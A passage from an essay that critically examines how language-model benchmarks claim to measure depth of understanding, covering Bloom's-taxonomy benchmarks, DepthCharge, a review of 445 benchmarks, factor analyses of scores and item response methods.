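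| Unchanged | Remember | Remember | 54–83% | 32–61% |
| Renamed | Apply | Understand | 22–58% | 24–55% |
| Rewritten | Understand | Apply | 72–94% | 88–96% |
| Transplanted | Analyze | Analyze | 3–23% | 58–72% |

Neither set of labels produces a steady fall in either column. The transplanted bugs were the hardest in the first experiment but easier than the originals in the second. Ma and colleagues think this is because the second experiment used a different repair system, SWE-agent, which can look through the whole project. If so, the low scores at "analyze" in the first experiment partly reflect how little of the code the systems had access to. In the second experiment, every model also fixed more transplanted bugs than renamed ones, so each must have passed some bugs at "analyze" that it failed at "understand", which a cumulative hierarchy doesn't allow.

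The rewritten bugs were easy partly because each program fitted into a single file and its tests were narrow. One function had to split up a command containing names such as "$HOME", but its only test was "$HOME" by itself, so a fix passed even though it would have mishandled a longer command. Ma and colleagues checked a sample of 50 rewritten bugs by hand for each combination of system and model. On average, only 43.5% had a genuine repair, while 87.6% of the full set had passed the tests. They checked only this level by hand, so we can't tell whether the rewritten bugs would still be the easiest if people had checked all the fixes.

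The renaming result is the most informative, whichever Bloom's level it belongs to. Renaming doesn't alter what the code does, yet the share of bugs fixed fell significantly in all 24 comparisons. Memory explains at least some of the drop. GPT-3.5 could reproduce the exact fix for one Defects4J bug when given only the bug's identifying number. When Ma and colleagues renamed the functions in that bug's code, both repair systems running on GPT-3.5 kept submitting the old fix, with function names that no longer existed.

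But names also help people follow a program, and a programmer would probably struggle if every name were a random string. The study has no human baseline, so we don't know how much of the drop is specific to models.

Ma and colleagues also added or removed comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how a program runs. They chose three bugs that all twelve combinations of system and model had fixed, and 70 of the 144 new attempts failed. Some would probably have failed anyway, because the researchers had picked only bugs with perfect first results. Still, 43 of the 48 attempts on one bug failed, compared with 8 of 48 on another. A change unrelated to depth can apparently lower a score as much as moving up a level.

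### Twenty thousand science questions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEMVerse*, collected 20,374 questions on mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry from other benchmarks and, without altering them, had GPT-4o assign each one a Bloom's level. They then tested 16 open models from Alibaba and Meta, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't describe the strongest current models. The table shows the scores of one of the largest, the version of Qwen3-14B without instruction training.

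| Level | Mathematics | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 77% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| Understand | 0% | 67% | 87% | 92% |
| Apply | 70% | 36% | 29% | 25% |
| Analyze | 41% | 60% | 39% | 37% |
| Evaluate | 53% | 67% | 50% | 70% |
| Create | 13% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models get significantly worse at the higher levels and that this trend is consistent across subjects. In biology, all 16 models did better at "evaluate" than at "remember". All 16 also did better at "analyze" than at "apply" in the three sciences, but better at "apply" in mathematics.

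Some of the levels contain very few questions. Every model scored either 0% or 100% at "create" in biology, as we would expect if there were only one question. The chemistry scores at "understand" are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests 13 questions. Li and colleagues describe a "massive leap" at this level, from 60% to 90%, between the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In chemistry, that would be four more correct answers. The larger model gained about three points in physics and lost about three in biology.

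The larger groups of questions have a different problem, because they mix dissimilar sources. The mathematics questions range from school word problems to olympiad problems. If GPT-4o labelled most of the word problems "apply" and most of the olympiad problems "analyze", the drop in scores between these levels would mainly reflect difficulty. The physics questions include everyday ones with two options and graduate-level ones with up to ten, so the score expected from guessing ranges from 50% down to 10%. A group with more two-option questions would have higher scores even if the models knew nothing.

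Li and colleagues anticipated part of this. They told GPT-4o not to confuse a question's level with its difficulty. Graduate students then reviewed a tenth of the labels, with agreement scores between 0.87 and 0.92. But the students were judging whether GPT-4o's labels were reasonable, and two people who both find a label reasonable might have chosen different ones from scratch. Even perfect labels wouldn't make the questions at each level equally difficult in other respects.

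The study also gives a questionable example of a model that knows the facts but can't reason with them. The question asks which of the four fundamental forces a "pure gauge theory", a type of theory in particle physics, can never describe. Qwen3-14B reasoned that gauge theories describe the other three forces but not gravity, and answered "gravitational". The answer in the key is the weak nuclear force. Li and colleagues write that the model's answer contradicts its reasoning, but it follows from that reasoning. The model's answer differs from the key because of the physics, or perhaps because of what the question means, and neither difference is a failure to analyse.

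### Creating by multiple choice

For BloomBench, a benchmark by Abootorabi and colleagues, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each question for a particular level. The benchmark has 7,747 four-option questions about photographs and other images, in English and Arabic. The averages below are for eight models on the English questions, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Level | Average score |
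|---|---|
| Remember | 84% |
| Understand | 92% |
| Apply | 81% |
| Analyze | 87% |
| Evaluate | 88% |
| Create | 80% |

The order of the levels was the same in Arabic, with scores about 4 to 7 points lower. "Create" came last, but "apply" was next to last and "evaluate" was second. The range was only 12 points.

In a typical "create" question in BloomBench, the model is given several endings for a poem and picks the one that best meets requirements such as rhyming and fitting the story. Under the taxonomy, this is evaluating rather than creating. Maya's last question would also become an evaluating question if the teacher listed four experiments for measuring gravity on the Moon and asked which would work. She could pick the pendulum by ruling out the other three, even if she couldn't design an experiment herself.

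Abootorabi and colleagues call this "discriminative creativity" and describe it as a prerequisite for producing new work. It may be, but models can be good at one and bad at the other. In the Potemkin benchmark, models wrote good examples of psychological biases but recognised them poorly, and in game theory the reverse was true. Abootorabi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the competence of the models they tested "does not transfer to generative tasks", although none of their questions requires a model to generate anything. They acknowledge elsewhere that multiple choice may miss some abilities.

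Gemini 3 Pro reviewed an eighth of the questions for quality and flagged 15 of the 969 as possibly wrong. People who went through the same sample found no other errors. This is good evidence that the questions have correct answers, but the poem questions suggest that some questions don't require the kind of thinking they are labelled with.

The scoring method made a much bigger difference than the level. Normally, software reads the letter that a model chooses. The researchers also tried calculating the probability that the model assigned to the text of each option, averaged over its tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), and taking the most probable option as the model's answer. Gemma 3 27B scored 88% on the English questions with the first method and 34% with the second.

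Abootorabi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that a model relies on surface patterns. But on the "remember" questions, the same model scored 86% with the first method and 14% with the second, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. A score this low suggests that the second method is biased towards certain wrong options, perhaps because of their length or wording.

### Depth as a series of follow-up questions

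DepthCharge uses "depth" in another sense. Instead of sorting questions in advance, Sheppert questions a model about whatever it has just mentioned, as an examiner might in an oral exam. The procedure works like this:

1. Software picks several starting points within a subject. For influenza, these might be its causes and symptoms.
2. For each starting point, it looks up a fact in a published source and turns it into a question.
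3. The model under test answers, and a second model checks whether the answer contains the fact.
4. If it does, the second model picks out concepts from the answer, and the next questions are about those. A wrong answer ends that line of questioning.
5. There are 30 questions at every depth, shared among the surviving lines. If ten lines survive, each gets three questions.

The sources become more specialised every three depths. Depths 1 to 3 use summaries from Wikipedia, depths 4 to 6 use its more detailed sections, and depths 7 to 9 use professional sources such as clinical guidelines. The next depths use research papers, and the final ones use research from the past two years.

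If A(d) is the share of right answers at depth d, the cumulative survival is

S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d),

and the final score, called the expected valid depth, is the sum

S(1) + S(2) + … + S(D),

where D is the last depth reached. Questioning stops when survival falls below 20%, or at depth 15. In Sheppert's example, a model gets 4 out of 5 questions right, then 2 out of 4, then 1 out of 2. Its survival is 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2, so its expected valid depth is 1.4.

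Sheppert tested five unnamed commercial models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Their scores on the new measure ranged from 3.45 to 7.55, while their overall accuracy ranged only from 73% to 87%. Sheppert argues that the measure can show differences between models that accuracy does not.

Much of this contrast comes from the formula, which compounds small differences in accuracy. A model that got 90% right at every depth would have an expected valid depth of about 7, and one that got 80% right would have just over 3, so a ten-point difference in accuracy more than doubles the score. This may be a sensible way to score a conversation in which one mistake ruins everything that follows, but it doesn't mean that one model's knowledge goes twice as deep.

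The models also didn't all answer the same questions, because each model's answers determined its next questions. A model that mentions only familiar concepts may get easier follow-up questions than one that mentions obscure ones. Sheppert limits this by fixing the type of source at each depth. The marking adds some uncertainty too. When three models marked the same 100 answers, they all agreed on 77, although the tested models ranked in the same order whichever model did the marking.

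The models' scores fell steadily with depth, from 92–100% on questions from Wikipedia summaries to 52–84% on those from Wikipedia's detailed sections and 17–77% on those from professional sources. But Sheppert made all the questions factual, in forms such as "What is", "Which" and "Name the", so that software could check the answers. Nearly all of them belong to Bloom's "remember" level, and the deeper ones only require rarer facts.

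Sheppert says the aim is to compare how deeply models understand, and gives the example question of which mutations let the influenza virus resist the drug oseltamivir. A doctor could understand drug resistance well without knowing the names of these mutations, and a student could memorise one of the names, "H275Y", without knowing what a mutation is. Sheppert also reports that a common type of error was describing the general idea correctly without the exact term. A teacher who wanted to test understanding would give at least some credit for that.

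DepthCharge is a reasonable way to measure knowledge of specialised facts, which may be what matters to somebody choosing a model to look up drug interactions. Its follow-up format could also test understanding if the questions were different. For example, when a model mentions that the virus uses the enzyme neuraminidase to release new particles from an infected cell, the tester could ask what would happen to the infection if a drug blocked the enzyme. Hestenes questioned graduate students about colliding vehicles in much the same way. However, software can't mark answers to such questions by looking for a single fact.

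### When a falling score reflects depth

Scores can fall from one level to the next even when depth has no effect. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, whatever their level. If 80 of the 100 recall questions are easy but only 20 of the 100 analysis questions are, the model will score 82% on recall and 58% on analysis, a 24-point gap that comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

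Comparing only questions that are equally difficult could hide a real weakness in analysis. Some analysis questions are difficult because they require analysis, and the only recall questions as difficult as these may be about obscure facts. Testers should instead control for features that make a question harder without raising its Bloom's level, such as long texts, awkward arithmetic, rare facts and extra answer options.

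*StructEval* (2024) starts with one question, identifies what that question is meant to test, and has a model write new questions about the same thing at all six levels. This keeps the topic fixed, which STEMVerse doesn't do. However, the last step is to choose the best questions and make them more challenging, so the levels may still differ in incidental difficulty.

For gravity, a tester could pair the question "Does the Earth's gravity reach 400 km above the ground?" with "A pen floats beside an astronaut in orbit. Is the Earth pulling on it?" Both are yes-or-no questions of about the same length, with no arithmetic. The first requires the student to recall a fact, and the second to recognize that it still holds when appearances suggest otherwise. The answer to both is yes, so the test would also need pairs where the answer is no. If, over dozens of such pairs on different concepts, a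 model got most of the first kind right and many of the second kind wrong, depth would be a good explanation for the gap. Rewording the questions would help rule out a problem with one phrase, like the word "comoving" in the relativity test.

Floating pens are a common example in physics textbooks, though, so a model may have memorised the answer. A tester would do better to invent new situations and check that people who understand gravity find them easy.

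## A review of 445 benchmarks, and later attempts to measure validity

The weaknesses of the tests described so far are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Only about half offered any evidence that the scores measured the intended ability. Other researchers have looked for such evidence by checking which tests' scores correlate across hundreds or thousands of models. The main difficulty is that strong models tend to do well on every test, so a high correlation between two tests is poor evidence that they measure the same ability.

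### How 29 experts read 445 papers

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers that six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology published between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened out papers such as those that measured only a model's speed or energy use, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445. For each paper, the experts recorded the definition of the ability being tested, the source of the questions, the scoring method and the claims made from the results.

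To check the coding, the researchers had 46 of the papers reviewed twice. The average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is calculated with the same formula as the correction for guessing, using the share of matching codes instead of the share of right answers. On a coding question with two options, 0.524 would mean the reviewers agreed 76% of the time, and with four options, 64%. Most papers had only one main reviewer, so the percentages from the review are approximate.

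Four of the findings matter most for tests of understanding:

- Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested, meaning that the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition.
- Human exams and other existing sources supplied questions for 38.2% of the benchmarks, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks.
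- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether a lead of two points is more than luck.
- Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, and a comparison with people in 32.4%.

The 53.4% is probably an overestimate, because Bean and colleagues counted papers that presented any evidence or argument for validity, such as that the tasks came from real work, without requiring that it be strong. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. It stops at 2024, so it includes neither PhysiCo nor the Potemkin benchmark.

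### Advice for testing a single concept

Several of the review's eight closing recommendations apply to a test of one concept. The first is to define what the test covers and excludes, and to measure its parts separately. A gravity test would then have separate scores for falling objects, orbits and tides, so a reader could see that a model had failed only on orbits, which a single total would not show.

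Another recommendation is to measure only the ability in question. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a layout for computer data, so a model that knows the answer can still lose marks for formatting. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such incidental skills separately and letting the model try again after a formatting mistake.

They also want questions that represent the full range of possible questions. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger numbers. Finally, testers should study the model's errors. If most of them are failures to use the concept, that supports the test's validity, but if most have another cause, the test needs changing.

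Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators described the problems as useful for probing "informal reasoning", and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not affect the score. Bean and colleagues would prefer every model to write a mathematical expression for the software to evaluate, so that all models get the same help. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but want a clearer argument before anyone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

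The advice is mostly untested. Bean and colleagues did not check whether benchmarks that follow more of it better predict models' performance elsewhere.

### Why every test correlates with every other

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a thesis by one of the review's co-authors, sets two conditions for saying that a group of tests measures a particular ability. The tests should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history test as with another mathematics test, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

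An invented example shows how the second condition can fail. Eight models take three tests:

| Model | Size | Physics | History | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| B | Small | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| C | Small | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| D | Small | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| E | Large | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| F | Large | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| G | Large | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| H | Large | 60% | 70% | 85% |

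Each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. To extract a common factor, we assume that a model's score on test i, once standardised, is

x(i) = λ(i)F + e(i),

where F is the factor, λ(i) is the test's loading on it, and e(i) is whatever affects that test alone. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so with three tests we can solve for each loading:

λ(1) = √( r(1,2) × r(1,3) / r(2,3) ) = √0.8 = 0.89.

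The other two loadings are the same. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for, here 80%. With more than three tests, one set of loadings can rarely reproduce every correlation exactly, so software searches for the set that fits them most closely.

This factor reflects the difference in size between the four small models and the four large ones, although it looks like general intelligence. Within each group, the correlation between any two tests is exactly zero. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated in schoolchildren because older children are taller and know more words.

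Real scores show a factor of this kind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks on a leaderboard of recent models. The correlations between benchmarks were all positive, with a mean of 0.79, and the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. A model's release date predicted about half the variation in that factor.

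In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gives three reasons why models' scores rise together. Developers design each new model to improve on earlier ones, so in a sample that spans several years, the later models do better on every test. The models also train on overlapping text from the internet, and companies work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. In people, one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on cognitive tests. Krakauer found 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% after models that reason at length arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, so the fall may be due to chance.

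Models still have strengths and weaknesses that a single number doesn't show. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates each model with one number that predicts most of its scores well, but cites another analysis that found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Zhu tried predicting each benchmark from the others and found that several factors worked slightly better than one average score, but this advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. The four benchmarks of professional and office work, the study's focus, did not form a factor of their own. A gravity test might similarly contain useful information about models without forming a separate factor.

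### Taking model size out of the scores

Kearns tried to separate a model's ability from its size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he subtracted the part of each score that the model's size predicted.

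His own "structured capabilities model" differs from ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It lets size influence the factors directly, and it assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve from chance level to 100%, as in item response theory. To fit such a curve, Kearns transformed each score B, with chance level c, into a quantity proportional to

log[ (B − c) / (1 − B) ].

On a four-option task, for example, a score of 62.5% is halfway between chance and perfect, so it becomes 0. This model produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest in tasks such as counting objects, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in tasks with many steps to keep track of. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size and that the general ability reported in an earlier study was illusory.

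His own results count against this explanation. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, which gave almost the same factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. Size had also accounted for less than half of the variation in that factor.

A more general objection to removing the effect of size is that, if larger models learn more physics, the adjustment also removes some of that knowledge from the scores. Removing the effect of age from children's vocabulary scores would similarly remove much of what the children had learned at school. The adjusted scores are useful for comparing models of similar size, but they don't measure how much physics a model knows.

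Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict scores on a task he had left out. Their predictions were more accurate than an existing method's on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Another way to account for a model's general strength is to check whether a test improves predictions beyond it. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models' scores on questions translated from English and on tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. Even with each model's size and skill in Swedish taken into account, scores on the translated questions explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores on Swedish entrance and licensing exams. They did not detectably improve predictions for questions about Swedish people and events.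 A tester could check in the same way whether a gravity test predicts success on new gravity problems better than a model's general physics score does.

### What models' answers reveal about the questions

Researchers can also use a table of answers to look for faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) assumes that all the questions on a benchmark measure one ability. If so, models that do well overall should be more likely to get each question right. A question that strong models miss more often than weak ones may be ambiguously worded or have a wrong answer in the key.

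Experts checked the questions that this method flagged on nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method was most accurate, 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. Flawed questions can greatly change a model's ranking. About 5% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K are invalid, according to earlier work that Truong and colleagues cite. Correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, because some of its apparent errors were due to faulty questions.

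A suspicious question may also be a good one that measures a second ability. Suppose a physics test is mostly in words but has one question with a diagram. If the models that are best with words are worst with diagrams, the strongest models overall will miss that question more often than weaker ones. Deleting it would make the test look more unified by narrowing what it covers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that several abilities can produce negative correlations, and they send flagged questions to experts instead of deleting them automatically.

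Testers should be equally careful with a question's discrimination. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that college mathematics and abstract algebra were relatively difficult and were among the subjects that separated models least. A test-maker who kept only questions with high discrimination would lose much of the advanced mathematics. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others, but their discrimination didn't carry over. Discrimination seems to depend a good deal on the question's wording.

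Other studies look for patterns in what each model gets right. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH questions. In their statistical model, the log-odds that model m answers question i correctly are

θ(m) + β(i) − d(m, i),

where θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the question is, and d is the distance between the two on a map. A question close to a model on the map is easier for it than its overall performance would suggest.

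One BBH task asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. On the map, its 250 questions form one cluster of the 145 whose answer is "No" and another of the 105 whose answer is "Yes", although the software that drew the map was not given the answers. Without following any directions, a model could score 58% on this task by always answering "No", or 42% by always answering "Yes".

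Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on questions with particular answers. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers, but removing this contribution moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. In a separate comparison on four benchmarks, questions with the same answer clustered more strongly when the researchers scored the models' choice of letter than when they scored the text of the option. Doing better on questions with particular answers may still partly reflect real ability. Luo and colleagues accept that questions with different answers can make different demands. For example, recognising that a route returns to its start may take different reasoning from recognising that it doesn't.

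Item response models can also show that a test is too easy. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) estimated the difficulty of 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best language models had abilities well above 3.0. If a question has a discrimination of 1, a language model with an ability of 3.0 has an 88% chance of answering it correctly at a difficulty of 1.0, and a 98% chance at a difficulty of −1.0.

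We learn little about the model from such questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. In the simplest case, the information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a right answer. It is 0.25 when P is 50%, about 0.1 at 88% and 0.02 at 98%. But the exact difficulties in *Lost in Benchmarks?* are uncertain, because the study estimated four properties of each question from at most 12 answers, one from each model.

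For this kind of work, researchers need models' answers to every question, but benchmark reports often give only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the answers in a standard form.

### A theory of what should go together

Correlations between tests are hard to interpret without a theory of which tests should correlate. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write such a theory before writing any questions. Cronbach and the psychologist Paul Meehl introduced the term "nomological network" for such a theory in 1955. The network describes how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable things, and the construct gets its meaning from those relations.

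Freiesleben describes four steps, with reasoning as his example:

1. Define the network. He borrows it from a well-established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number series, and is related to other abilities, such as working memory.
2. Build a test for each narrow task. Its questions should represent the task, and two independently written tests of the same task should agree.
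3. Combine these tests into a score for reasoning, and compare its correlations with the theory's predictions. Reasoning should go with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence.
4. Where the results conflict with the theory, revise the tests or the theory.

A network for gravity might predict that models that can explain tides also tend to solve problems about orbits, and that success on orbits depends much less on knowledge of poetry.

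Freiesleben prefers this approach to the two accounts of validity that most researchers would otherwise use. Borsboom's account requires that understanding exist inside the model and cause its answers, but research on how models work internally has so far mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Under Kane's account, researchers examine the steps from a score to a claim, but Freiesleben thinks this gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He doesn't see the accounts as strict rivals, since Kane thought that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

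Borsboom objects that correlations aren't enough. Freiesleben replies that if understanding does cause the answers, the predicted correlations should appear, so checking them is at least a necessary step. But the check is weak for language models, because nearly all tests correlate anyway. On Zhu's leaderboard, any prediction of a positive correlation between two benchmarks would have been right, and any prediction of no correlation would have been wrong, even if the two abilities had nothing to do with each other. In the table of eight models, for example, a correlation of 0.8 would appear to support the theory that physics depends on poetry. I think this is the best objection to using such networks for models.

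Researchers could partly avoid this by making predictions about models of similar size and age. For example, they could use a network for gravity to predict which of two equally strong models will do better on questions about tides, based on how each did on questions about orbits.

The fourth step is also difficult, because no rule determines whether the test or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is less mature than psychological theory. But his starting theory is about people, and he accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models.

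### Tests that researchers have validated only on people

Lin is warier of starting from human psychology and argues that researchers have to justify applying a human attribute to a model as part of the validation. They can't assume that a scale that works for people will work for models, because "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean."

Lin describes a study in which GPT models facing moral dilemmas seemed to have human-like preferences, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many preferences reversed. In another study, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. A personality questionnaire may have decades of evidence supporting it, but that evidence comes from people, who rarely answer like this.

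How much new evidence Lin asks for depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts into categories may only need to show that the sorting is accurate and reliable. Claiming that the model has anxiety or moral values also requires evidence about the construct. Lin suggests developing computational analogs, which are versions of psychological constructs that keep their role in a theory but allow for the differences between brains and computers. For understanding gravity, the analog might be the ability to apply the law correctly in new situations and under any wording, without assuming anything about how a pupil would picture it.

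One could object that this holds models to a higher standard than people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against dismissing an ability because a model doesn't show it in a recognisably human way, and against expecting models to do what people can't. Teachers don't revalidate a gravity test for each new pupil, but they have far more experience with pupils than researchers have with models.

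A harder problem is that researchers have no agreed measure of a model's understanding to check a new test against. The makers of the Force Concept Inventory used interviews with students for this, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. Lin's demand is easiest to meet for modest claims, such as the claim that a model will solve most orbit problems in a certain format, which researchers can test by giving the model more of those problems.

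### Failing despite knowing, and succeeding without knowing

Linguists follow Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Most English speakers stumble over "The key the guard the thief bribed carried was rusty", but they can work it out with time and a pencil. The usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run out of working memory.

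*Agentic Large Language Models* gives a comparable case for models. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the format a theory of mind test requires, but may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the test's story than to an incorrect one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair because people often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither.

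A score alone can't separate competence from performance. Suppose one model understands the concept in 90% of questions but loses a third of those to formatting mistakes and gets the rest wrong. A second model understands the concept in only 40% of questions, but it has no trouble with the format and uses a shortcut to answer a third of the remaining questions correctly. Both models score 60%.

Testers need different controls for the two models. For the first, they can check whether it handles the format when the content is trivial, or ask the same questions in another format. For the second, they need questions where the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

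Asking questions in matched pairs is a useful way to check whether correct answers reflect competence. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models this way on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. With chains of length 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 98.3% of questions correctly and got both questions right in 97.0% of pairs. At length 1,024, it still answered 73.1% correctly, but got both right in only 56.8% of pairs, close to the roughly 53% we would expect if its two answers were unrelated. So at that length, a right answer to one question was little evidence that the model could answer the other. Agreement within pairs isn't enough to show competence either, since a model can be consistently wrong.

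*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects to applying the distinction to current models, arguing that nothing in their design suggests that more time or working memory would change how they handle sentences like the one about the key. If so, a model's failures show what it can't do. The argument may be right about the sentences and models the paper discusses, but it doesn't hold for models in general. GPT-5.2, for example, stopped making mistakes on the question about the falling pendulum once its reasoning was turned on.

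### When a model has finished learning

A summative test comes after teaching, but it is less clear when a language model's teaching ends. Developers train it on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, and may update it after release. A test result for one version may not hold for the next, because further training can remove abilities as well as add them.

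Even a single version of a model can count as several test-takers. The leaderboard that Zhu used lists 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Keeping only one configuration of each model raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%. The settings can also change a verdict on understanding. From the pendulum question, a tester could report that "GPT-5.2" does or doesn't grasp the physics, depending on whether they had turned reasoning on.

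Developers also test models during training, which is a formative use if they change the training in response to the scores. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* chooses questions that suit the model's ability at each stage, much as a teacher gives harder exercises to a class that is improving. This becomes a problem when developers report the same benchmark as a final result. Bean and colleagues point out that repeated attempts to raise a score on a popular benchmark favour methods that suit its questions, even if nobody trains on them. They recommend holding some questions back so that testers have a set that played no part in development.

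A test prompt may contain three solved problems before the one being scored, and the model can learn from them without any change to its parameters. The score then describes what the model can do with those examples. Similarly, if a student could consult worked examples during an exam, we would not compare her mark directly with that of a student who had none.

The same question arises with tools. A model with a calculator can't lose marks on a gravity problem through bad arithmetic, so its score better measures whether it chose the right calculation. With a search engine, it can look up the law of gravitation, so a recall question mostly tests whether it can search. It might also find the answer to a harder question already discussed online. A company choosing an assistant for its engineers should test the model with the tools they will use. A researcher who wants to know what the model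 learned in training should test it without tools, or test it both ways and report the difference.
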